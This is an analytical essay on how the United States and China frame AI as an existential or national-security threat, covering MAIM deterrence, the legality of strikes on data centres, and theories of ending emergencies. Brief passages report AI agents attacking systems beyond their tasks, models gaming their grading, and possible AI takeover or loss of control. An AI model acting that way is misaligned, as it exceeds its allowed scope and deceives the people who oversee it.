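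Governments can agree on particular rules without sharing a definition of AI safety, as when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither study can show securitization in the full sense, because both analyse what officials and experts wrote, and securitization also requires an audience to accept that AI is a threat.

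### Two earlier claims about national survival

Both governments were treating AI as a security matter well before these studies. Jinghan Zeng argued in a 2021 article, *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, that China's central government used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power made the message easier to accept. Zeng thought the policy might backfire by turning China inward and hurting its ambition to lead in AI.

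In the United States, the best-known description of AI as a threat to the nation came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over its development in a secret programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. He also wrote of protecting the "free world", a referent object larger than a state but smaller than humanity.

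Critics in the AI safety community used Sears's theory to criticize the essay. They argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe, and that he had dismissed a pause without seriously considering it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as he thought, a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack first. They also doubted that a government that saw itself as racing for survival would ever pause to use its lead for safety work. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

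Aschenbrenner's defenders reasonably replied that he thought researchers could learn to control superintelligence in months, so a lead of a year or two would give them enough time, but a lead of a month or two would not. Some readers accepted that he had ignored the alternatives but still thought he was more likely to be right about the best course. Others thought political opposition to AI regulation was so strong that national security officials were the only allies available. The disagreement depends on whether a leader who has won a race for survival would then slow down. Securitization theory gives some reason to doubt this, because returning an issue to ordinary politics takes a separate effort, and the people who ran the emergency often have reasons to resist it.

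### Both claims in one essay

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was proposing to use the American lead in AI to improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The AI Daily Brief reported that he was also among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who had asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI.

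Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

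Amodei's argument is mostly risk logic, apart from the speed he feared. The near-term danger he described in most detail was enormous economic damage, his remedy resembled bank supervision, and he said that training need not halt. But he used threat logic when he discussed China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agreed with the American Treasury Secretary that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that China could, for example, use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

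Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. Amodei does address both possibilities, which weakens this objection. He says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their AI, and that they will have a military advantage if they keep it. Bauschard's stronger objection is that Amodei never says what China would have to lead in, by how much, or for how long. A better test score would not by itself give China more drones. Unless the lead that matters is defined, nobody can calculate how far it would be safe to slow down.

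Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as "further proof" that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. A Chinese researcher added that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. These were predictable responses from a rival, but Xiang's point is hard to answer. A chip ban may allow more time for safety work in the United States, but it gives China a reason to treat talk of human survival as cover for national advantage.

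*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a *Washington Post* column published five days after Amodei's essay, merged the threat to the nation with the threat to humanity. Marc Thiessen wrote that the real AI threat "to humanity" was that Americans might panic, slow down and lose an arms race to China, so the measure he wants would protect one country's lead. He also described a point of no return, quoting Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, who said that a country which fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could always build more missiles if it fell behind, but a country with better AI can use it to build better AI still. It may be true that the follower would never catch up, but only if it can't copy, steal or buy what the leader has made.

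Deadlines of this kind can move. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expected transformative AI. In one, America had tightened its chip controls and democracies set the rules. In the other, America had failed to act and Chinese companies had caught up. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Amodei had offered a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025, with the decisive technology due in 2026 or 2027. A forecast that is off by a year or two can still be roughly right, but advocates can use each new date to argue that there is no time for a slower policy.

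Some warnings did not involve a rival state. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, the worry was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This warning presents humanity as in danger, but it is not quite an extinction claim, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano has great authority among researchers but can't order a company to stop, so under the theory his warning can only prepare an audience for someone who has that power.

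China's security minister, Chen Yixin, described different dangers in an April 2026 editorial in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. He listed six kinds of threat to China, which ranged from foreign-backed subversion and separatism to the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he saw military AI as a key front in that contest. He returned to AI in an essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeared. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes his main fear as the loss of social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberattacks; he did not mention human extinction.

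For Chen, the referent object is China's political and social order, which fits what Guo and Zhang found in Chinese policy texts and what Zeng had written five years earlier. His fears still overlap with American ones, particularly about cyberattacks. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. They were due to discuss AI security at the White House on 24 September. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi responding to a request for a slowdown by telling the Americans to do something about their AI if they were worried about losing control of it.

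### Have extraordinary measures followed?

If audiences had fully accepted either claim, governments would by now be able to take measures that ordinary politics forbids or delays. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a way to distinguish such measures from ordinary politics. A rule that developers must report how they train and test large models is ordinary politics, since drug companies and aircraft makers face similar rules. A system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain level of capability would probably require securitization first. By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had stopped the development of more powerful models, a step that the claim about humanity might justify.

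The claim about national survival has led to more activity, most of it within existing law. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and government data to speed up science. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it was a fairly normal research programme, run by the Department of Energy within its existing authority and budget.

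The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic looks more exceptional. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the ruling still stood.

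This case is closer to stretching a rule than to suspending one. The Pentagon followed an ordinary legal process in that it relied on statutes, the company sued, and judges examined the government's reasons and disagreed about them. But its use of those statutes was much less ordinary. Supply-chain laws exist mainly to prevent sabotage or spying through equipment that a government buys, and the Pentagon applied them to an American company after a dispute over terms of use. The majority's reasoning could also apply widely, since most software companies can change their products after selling them.

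The dispute is also poor evidence that anyone has accepted an existential claim about AI. The government's case concerned its dependence on a supplier, and it could have made much the same case about a satellite supplier. Liu Shaoshan, one of the Chinese researchers Stan quotes, may have explained the dispute better than either existential claim does. He said that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that sees a company this way is unlikely to let it set conditions.

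Export controls are easier to classify as ordinary policy. Although Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, describes them as strategic logic imposed from above on commercial technology, states have licensed sensitive exports for decades without declaring an emergency. The American limits on chips for China, which date from 2022, are unusually broad, but officials issue and revise them under an export law that Congress passed in 2018.

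China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The closest thing to an emergency measure is an interim rule, described by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that requires exporters to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Otherwise the draft sets up licences and exemptions, as export law usually does.

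The details suggest that the ministry wants to keep a valuable national asset at home while still selling access to it. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use that model through a website or an app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases would be exempt. These rules would do little against an AI system that endangered everyone, because it would be dangerous wherever its servers were.

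## Whether treating rival AI progress as an existential threat would remove the restraints on force

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected that if one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other during the Cold War.

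*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the only country with superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that nobody could resist it, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would see the project as an imminent threat to their existence. They could also disrupt it, because AI development is still vulnerable. A government that knew this would hesitate to race, and the rivals might eventually agree on limits that each could check.

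Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. They add that this could produce a system nobody controls, which would endanger even the builder's allies. In making their proposal, they therefore appeal to the survival of both nations and humanity.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He assumes that the United States is ahead and asks what China would do. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did that, he gives a 60 percent chance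 that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these guesses imply about a 25 percent chance that China acts and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which is a large risk for a policy meant to keep the peace.

### Self-defence or coercion

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Their commentary appeared at RAND, an American research organization that advises the government. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a government would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme under pressure as by having it wrecked, and so may as well carry on.

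Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. In their view, the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and threatening to sabotage it only preserves some balance of power. They also argue that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures against it. This last step is dangerous because any sensible owner protects an expensive data centre, so a rival that treats protection as evidence of hostility leaves an innocent government no safe way to behave.

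The reply about self-defence has some moral weight, since nobody wants to wait while a neighbour becomes invincible. But a threat can be both defensive and coercive, and whether a project is a bid for dominance depends largely on what its owner means to do later. An American company may be training a model to sell to accountants, while officials in Beijing may see the start of an attempt to rule them. European rulers fought for centuries to preserve the balance of power, but the UN Charter does not include it among the grounds for force.

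Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as officials come to understand superintelligence, norms will change, so that states become more accepting of sabotage "in the name of self-preservation" and governments find it easy to justify. In the terms of securitization theory, they are predicting that audiences at home and abroad will accept a claim about survival. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but the later nuclear stand-off never gave either side a legal right to attack first.

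### The gaps in the law

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, but training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack, and hardly any rule forbids it. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, a 2025 article on how the law treats preparation for war, Lubin divides such preparation into developing weapons, placing forces and capabilities in advance, intelligence, and military training. He finds that the Charter restricts these activities only in part. Massing ammunition on a border might be an illegal threat of force, arming rebels an illegal intervention, and planting malware in a foreign network a violation of sovereignty. Lawyers dispute how far each of these rules extends, and none clearly covers a country's domestic work on AI.

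Lubin wants new treaties, or new readings of existing rules, because choices that engineers build into military AI in peacetime can lead to war crimes later. A frightened government might instead conclude that force is the only remedy left. But a state has less right to act against a rival that has broken no rule. It cannot even take countermeasures, which are non-violent breaches of international law permitted only in response to another state's wrongdoing.

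Imminence is harder still to establish. Unlike a missile launch, which happens at a definite moment, an AI project improves a little every month. Delaney notes that even recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, so the leader could go through it in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to object.

Some governments have already loosened the test of imminence. In 2017 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, endorsed a list of factors that included the likely scale of an attack and whether there would be another chance to stop it. A government could argue that it will have no other chance once its rival has superintelligence. This is probably the best legal argument for a strike, but it fails because Wright's factors apply to an attack that someone is expected to launch, and a rival training a model may have no plan to attack anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja call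 sole access to superintelligence an "imminent threat", but they mean that the rival will soon be able to attack, not that it is expected to.

The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a government that wanted to use force against either would have to argue that some other rule allowed it.

| What the government does | What it would have to argue | How the argument stands |
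|---|---|---|
| Spies on the project | No general rule bans espionage | Disputed, but states rarely treat it as force |
| Interferes by cyber means, with no physical damage | This is below the level of force and violates no one's sovereignty | A stretch that many states would reject |
| Destroys equipment by cyber means | Self-defence against a coming attack | Probably illegal force, with some doubt about the threshold |
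| Bombs a data centre because of what it may produce | Preventive self-defence, or self-preservation | Open violation |
| Bombs a data centre that is directing an armed attack | Ordinary self-defence | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |

As long as an operation causes no physical damage, a government can exploit real disagreement about what the rules mean. Lubin cites the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2020 that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace seems to violate international law. A government that fired missiles at a data centre in a country that had attacked nobody could only stretch the term "armed attack", and few governments would agree that a training run is one. The attacker could still send the Security Council a letter citing Article 51, but the country it struck would have a much stronger claim to self-defence under that article.

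### Why the restraints might give way

By August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, was recommending that the United States prepare for such a strike. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he urged the government to study what it could do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The options ranged from diplomacy to attacks on Chinese data centres. Stokes no longer holds office, but officials could take up his advice.

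Arguments for a strike usually assume that a lost AI lead cannot be regained. Stokes's report only partly supports this assumption. It describes several ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives, so being first would not automatically bring dominance. RAND has developed the idea of a "decisive economic advantage" to work out when an early lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing and when it is only a head start. A government would need to know which kind of lead it faced before deciding whether to bomb, but nobody currently knows how to tell.

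There is better evidence for the premise that time is short. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It tracks the length of tasks that models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate, a project six months behind the leader could handle tasks only about a third as long. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping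 with the research. These were largely software tasks, so the figures do not show how soon a lead would yield better weapons. METR was also describing AI that helps researchers, while Hendrycks and Khoja use "recursion" to mean AI that replaces them.

The legal argument for a strike has a problem whether a recursion would be fast or slow. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks one might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. But that would also leave time for negotiation, a demand for inspections or a vote at the United Nations, so a strike would fail the *Caroline* test. If Abecassis is right, the claim of imminence is stronger, but a government would have to order the attack within days on evidence it could hardly check.

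The evidence would be poor in any case. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection to MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake. They say the race creates this danger with or without their proposal. That is fair, but it does not help a parliament or an ally judge the claim. International inspectors could at least visit Iraq's reactor before Israel bombed it in 1981, but there are no such inspectors for AI. A leader who said that a recursion had begun in Shanghai would be relying on secret intelligence about a technical threshold that experts cannot define precisely.

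Some evidence suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people impatient with procedure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after an imagined breakthrough in AGI. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual processes. This is very close to what securitization theory predicts. But the participants did not face a real war, and an aggressive response need not involve force.

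RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning from game theory, modeling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the model less stable still. However, these results depend on the values that the paper's author assigned to each outcome, and they might not hold for a government that feared retaliation more.

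*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND paper, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that might tempt a state to attack before a rival reaches AGI. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took from this work that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. He saw a risk that people who advise governments might persuade a leader to attack by explaining how much AI could change the world. If he is right, warning leaders accurately about AI could be as dangerous as exaggerating.

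### Why the restraints might hold

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a Lawfare article by Goldstein and Salib (2025), argues that the fact that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons matters more than which of them gets AGI first. Nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, their computers are not connected to outside networks, and many of them are on submarines that are extremely hard to find. A country with AGI might therefore be unable to disarm a nuclear rival. The country that lost the race would lose much of its power to intervene abroad, for example in the South China Sea, but could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

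On that view, people who claim that a rival's lead threatens national survival are confusing the loss of influence with the loss of the country. Goldstein and Salib admit they are unsure. If AGI did threaten nuclear arsenals, governments might give more people the authority to launch or build systems that fire automatically, and either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

A strike would probably come while the target's nuclear weapons still worked, since it would aim to stop the rival before AGI changed the balance. Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, answered Stokes's report by arguing that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to respond with conventional missile strikes on American bases in Asia and targets in the United States, and to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready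 as soon as possible. Hu does not speak for the government, and he noted that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public. But Stokes accepts that strikes could lead to general war, and the American arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless for the same reason.

Even a successful strike might not work for long. Delaney thinks a country could continue AI development in protected sites or spread its training across many places. He also gives the counter-argument that advanced computing is now concentrated in a few places and would take a great deal of time and money to move or protect. The attacker might gain a year or two, but the delay would be worth little without a plan for using it. The target would have lost its reasons to negotiate and might rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after 1981.

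Alternatives to force also weaken the legal case for using it, because self-defence must be necessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a threat of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In April 2026, RAND published a strategy called "AGI Rideout", which would make American AI harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Neither approach would stop a determined rival from reaching superintelligence, but if better defences would let a country survive a rival's lead, it cannot claim that bombing was its only choice.

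Many of the people who would have to accept the threat also doubt it. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, openly ridiculed Stokes's proposal. Such doubts would do little to prevent a single night of strikes, and even less to prevent unannounced sabotage. Wilkins quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", so a government could find them tempting as well as legally unclear.

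RAND's analysis of the geopolitical risks of an AGI race suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. Fear of a specific nuclear war may well outweigh fear of AGI while it does not yet exist, although this could change as it gets closer.

### Two strikes, one calculation

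The inequality used earlier for a strike on a laboratory, (q − r)V > C, shows how much the decision depends on the rival's nuclear weapons. Here q is the chance of national destruction if the government obeys the law, r is the chance if it strikes, V is the value it places on survival, and C is the penalty for breaking the law. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose the government believes its country has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed because of a rival's AI project. A strike would delay the project but not end it, lowering the chance to 6 percent. If the rival cannot hit back, V is 1,000, and the penalty C is 20, the strike gains 40 (4 percent of V) and loses 20 to the penalty, for a net gain of 20.

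Suppose the rival has nuclear weapons, and the strike adds an 8 percent chance that the rival will destroy the attacker in retaliation. If we ignore the small overlap between the two dangers, r rises to 14 percent, and the strike makes destruction more likely than obeying the law would.

| Added chance of nuclear destruction | r | Net benefit if V is 1,000 | Net benefit if V is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
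| None | 6 percent | +20 | +380 |
| 3 percent | 9 percent | −10 | +80 |
| 8 percent | 14 percent | −60 | −420 |

The framing changes the decision only in the middle row, where the legal penalty is just enough to stop the strike when V is 1,000 but not when V is 10,000. In the bottom row the strike is a mistake at any value of V. However highly a government values survival, a strike makes sense only if it adds less nuclear risk than the 4 points of danger it removes. If a lawful alternative, such as a verified limit on training, would cut the danger from 10 percent to 7, the added nuclear risk would have to stay below 1 point.

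Goldstein and Salib's argument makes those conditions harder to meet. If AGI cannot defeat nuclear weapons, losing the race probably would not destroy the country, so q is small. If AGI can defeat them, q may be large, but the rival's missiles still work on the day of the strike. Leaders may misjudge all of this, and a government that was wrongly certain its rival would not retaliate would put itself in the top row of the table.

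### A nation or the species

An American leader who says that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten the nation's survival can bomb Chinese data centres and keep American ones running without contradicting himself. He would find this harder to justify at the United Nations, where any rule he proposed would have to apply to every country. Because American companies are ahead, a right to attack whoever is about to dominate through AI would for now mainly permit attacks on the United States.

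If the threat is human extinction, the leader's own projects are part of the danger, which is a reason for a joint treaty. RAND's game-theory model can produce conditions for cooperation instead of sabotage when it includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. RAND reached a related conclusion with another model of the race, in which the incentives favour speed until the players can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Each government would have to accept the danger and know that the other accepts it, which a speech in Washington cannot achieve by itself.

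The same framing can also support force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted the limits to apply to every country and states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke them, even at some risk of nuclear war. His proposal is much fairer than one that exempts the attacker, but that does not make it lawful. A treaty does not bind a country that never joined, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under other treaties. Enforcement by bombing would still require Security Council authorization or an armed attack that justified self-defence.

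The choice of referent object also changes how much nuclear retaliation deters. A strike meant to save the nation could start a nuclear war that destroys it. But a leader trying to save the species could conclude that a nuclear war, which some people would probably survive, is better than an AI that would kill everyone. Claiming that a rival's AI threatens humanity could therefore lead to greater risks than claiming that it threatens the nation, although it sounds more cooperative. One test of the claim about humanity is whether the government making it will stop its own AI programme. If it won't, a strike on its rival would leave much of the danger to humanity in place.

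### What would happen to each restraint

No government has publicly said it used force to stop a rival's AI project, so each conclusion in this table is an inference about how states would behave. The last column gives the most closely related observation for each.

| Reason to comply | Verdict for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project | Nearest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Weaker among allies who share the fear, intact elsewhere | Divided reactions to the attack on Iran in 2026 |
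| Reciprocity | Strong while both sides have data centres to lose | Hu's call to answer a strike in kind |
| Retaliation | The strongest restraint, though it would exist without the law | American caution in 1962, Russian caution toward NATO since 2022 |
| Precedent | Strong for the country that leads in AI, weak for one that has fallen behind | None for AI |
| Outcasting | Weak against economies as large as America's or China's | Heavy sanctions did not end Russia's war |
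| Management | Nearly absent until inspectors can examine AI projects | No international AI inspectorate exists |
| Legitimacy | Weaker at home, while other states still demand equal treatment | Criticism of the case for attacking Iran |
| Internalized procedure | Likely to bend for secret sabotage, firmer for an open strike | RAND participants who wanted to bypass normal processes |
| Acculturation | Could work either way, depending on the closest allies | None for AI |
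| Need for justification | Weak where the evidence is secret | Advocates already describe sabotage as self-defence |

Some of these restraints depend on who is ahead. Reciprocity and precedent should matter a great deal to the United States while it leads, since it has the most to lose if states begin attacking one another's data centres. An American government would have the least reason to protect the precedent against such attacks if China reached AGI first, which is the case Stokes was writing about. He has already used reciprocity to justify breaking a rule, arguing that the United States could lawfully steal China's AGI technology because China had stolen American ideas.

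If the United States or China treated the other's AI progress as an existential threat, it would probably still be restrained from attacking openly, mostly by fear of nuclear war. Legal restraints on secret sabotage would fail sooner, because governments already disagree about what the law forbids there. A single act of sabotage might do little harm, but the victim could mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

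A target without nuclear weapons would be in more danger. American companies have data centres in the Gulf, and Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, as part of a war that had already begun. If a government decided that its rival's most important training run was in such a country, it could make the same claim that its survival was at stake, with less reason to fear nuclear retaliation unless the rival had promised to defend the host country. Fear of retaliation would then do much less to reinforce the ban on force.

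## How extraordinary measures are limited and ended

The national emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was due to end after a year unless the president renewed it. He and his successors renewed it every year for more than two decades. Renewal takes only a notice from the president, so nobody has had to persuade an audience again. The National Emergencies Act also requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but they have mostly ignored this duty.

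Desecuritization returns an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde preferred it in the long run because securitization makes one course look necessary and gives power to a small group. Lene Hansen adds in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012) that securitization can stop people from changing their minds. For example, a government that has won the right to keep secrets can withhold the facts that would lead the public to withdraw its consent.

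Despite this preference, Wæver accepted that a situation can be bad enough to require securitization "in order to block the worst". For example, he approved of Europeans treating their continent's violent past as a threat, because fear of returning to it made neighbouring countries less likely to treat one another as enemies. But he refused to list the conditions that justify securitization, because he thought every political situation was unique and wanted people to take responsibility for each choice.

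### Four ways out

Hansen found four forms of desecuritization in the work of other scholars. In one, change through stabilization, the conflict continues but both sides stop treating every issue as part of it. Her example is détente, the easing of the Cold War for which Wæver first developed the idea. At Helsinki in 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's existing borders and communist governments made commitments on human rights. Accepting the borders helped reassure communist leaders, and the commitments gave dissidents something to cite, although Czechoslovakia still imprisoned some who did. Wæver acknowledged that reassuring a repressive government may help it survive.

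In replacement, one threat fades while another takes its place. Turkey, for instance, stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats but began to see northern Iraq as one. Some scholars, following Schmitt, think this must always happen because a political community needs an enemy.

Rearticulation removes a threat by settling the dispute behind it. Denmark and its German neighbours fought two wars over their borderlands between 1848 and 1864. A referendum in 1920 divided the territory, and later policies protected the minority on each side. The border is now hardly a political issue, and neither minority has taken up a new dispute. A follower of Schmitt could reply that by 1955 Denmark and West Germany were allies against the Soviet Union.

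Silencing drops an issue from security policy without giving the people concerned a political voice. After Sierra Leone's civil war, officials and aid organizations saw male ex-fighters as a danger to the peace and funded programmes to help them return to civilian life. They described women who had fought as abductees, camp followers or sex slaves, and the women missed out on that help. This case suggests that desecuritization is not always an improvement.

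A leader cannot return an issue to ordinary politics by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement still treats it as a matter of security. But a leader can cancel emergency powers by announcement, even if people remain afraid. Limits on an emergency, such as expiry dates, therefore have to apply to the powers, because fear cannot be made to end on a set date.

### When an emergency is justified

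Rita Floyd thinks a general preference for desecuritization is impractical when a threat is real. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), she notes that leaders who declare a threat usually believe in it, and that the Copenhagen School has no way to show them when they are wrong. Her just securitization theory adapts the criteria philosophers use to judge wars. She summarizes it in *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a debate about her book on the subject. The last column of this table applies each criterion to Britain's Covid lockdown.

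| Stage | Criterion | What it requires | Question about the lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to something's survival or essential character | Could the virus really have overwhelmed the hospitals? |
| | Just referent | The thing under threat serves basic human needs | Does the health service do so? |
| | Right intention | The securitizing actor sincerely wants to protect it | Were ministers trying to save lives or their careers? |
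| | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm | Would the lives saved outweigh the lost schooling and income? |
| | Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful options | Would advice alone have worked as well? |
| Conduct | Proportionality | Measures address only this threat | Did any rule have nothing to do with infection? |
| | Necessity | Measures work and do the least overall harm possible | Did playgrounds have to close? |
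| | Discrimination | Officials respect certain human rights | Did the police do so when they enforced the rules? |
| End | Timing | Measures stop once the threat is over, or at once if they were never just | Did restrictions outlast the danger? |
| | Action | The government announces the end and drops the measures | Did ministers repeal the rules? |
| | Long-term aim | Repair that makes a new emergency less likely | Did people harmed by the lockdown get help? |

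The first five criteria determine whether a government may securitize, but they do not require it to. Floyd thinks a government does have a duty to desecuritize once the threat has gone.

Floyd's requirement that a threat be real is her largest departure from the Copenhagen School, which declines to judge whether a threat exists. Under her theory, one can judge that Iraq's alleged weapons did not justify the 2003 invasion, because the stockpiles were not there. But people could be sure of that only after the invasion. The criterion is useful in advance only if somebody can check the claim that a threat exists.

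The second criterion fits badly with international law. Floyd argues that only democratic states can be just referent objects, because only they protect their people's autonomy. She accepts that an undemocratic government may still defend its innocent population. The UN Charter, however, gives every state the same right of self-defence. A democracy that relied on her theory could claim a right to protect its political system while denying that right to an autocratic rival. Meeting all the criteria would also not make an attack lawful.

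Floyd later argued that a state can sometimes have a duty to securitize. Just war theorists say that war must be a last resort, and she reasons that when securitization is the last resort, a state must use it. She compares three versions of the last-resort rule. If a state must first exhaust every alternative, the duty never arises, because the state could always try talking for another month. If it only has to expect that securitization will work best, the duty arises quickly, but securitization is then the best option rather than the last one. Floyd prefers a version in which the state must have tried the alternatives at least once and seen them fail. She concedes that this can do harm by delaying the best response.

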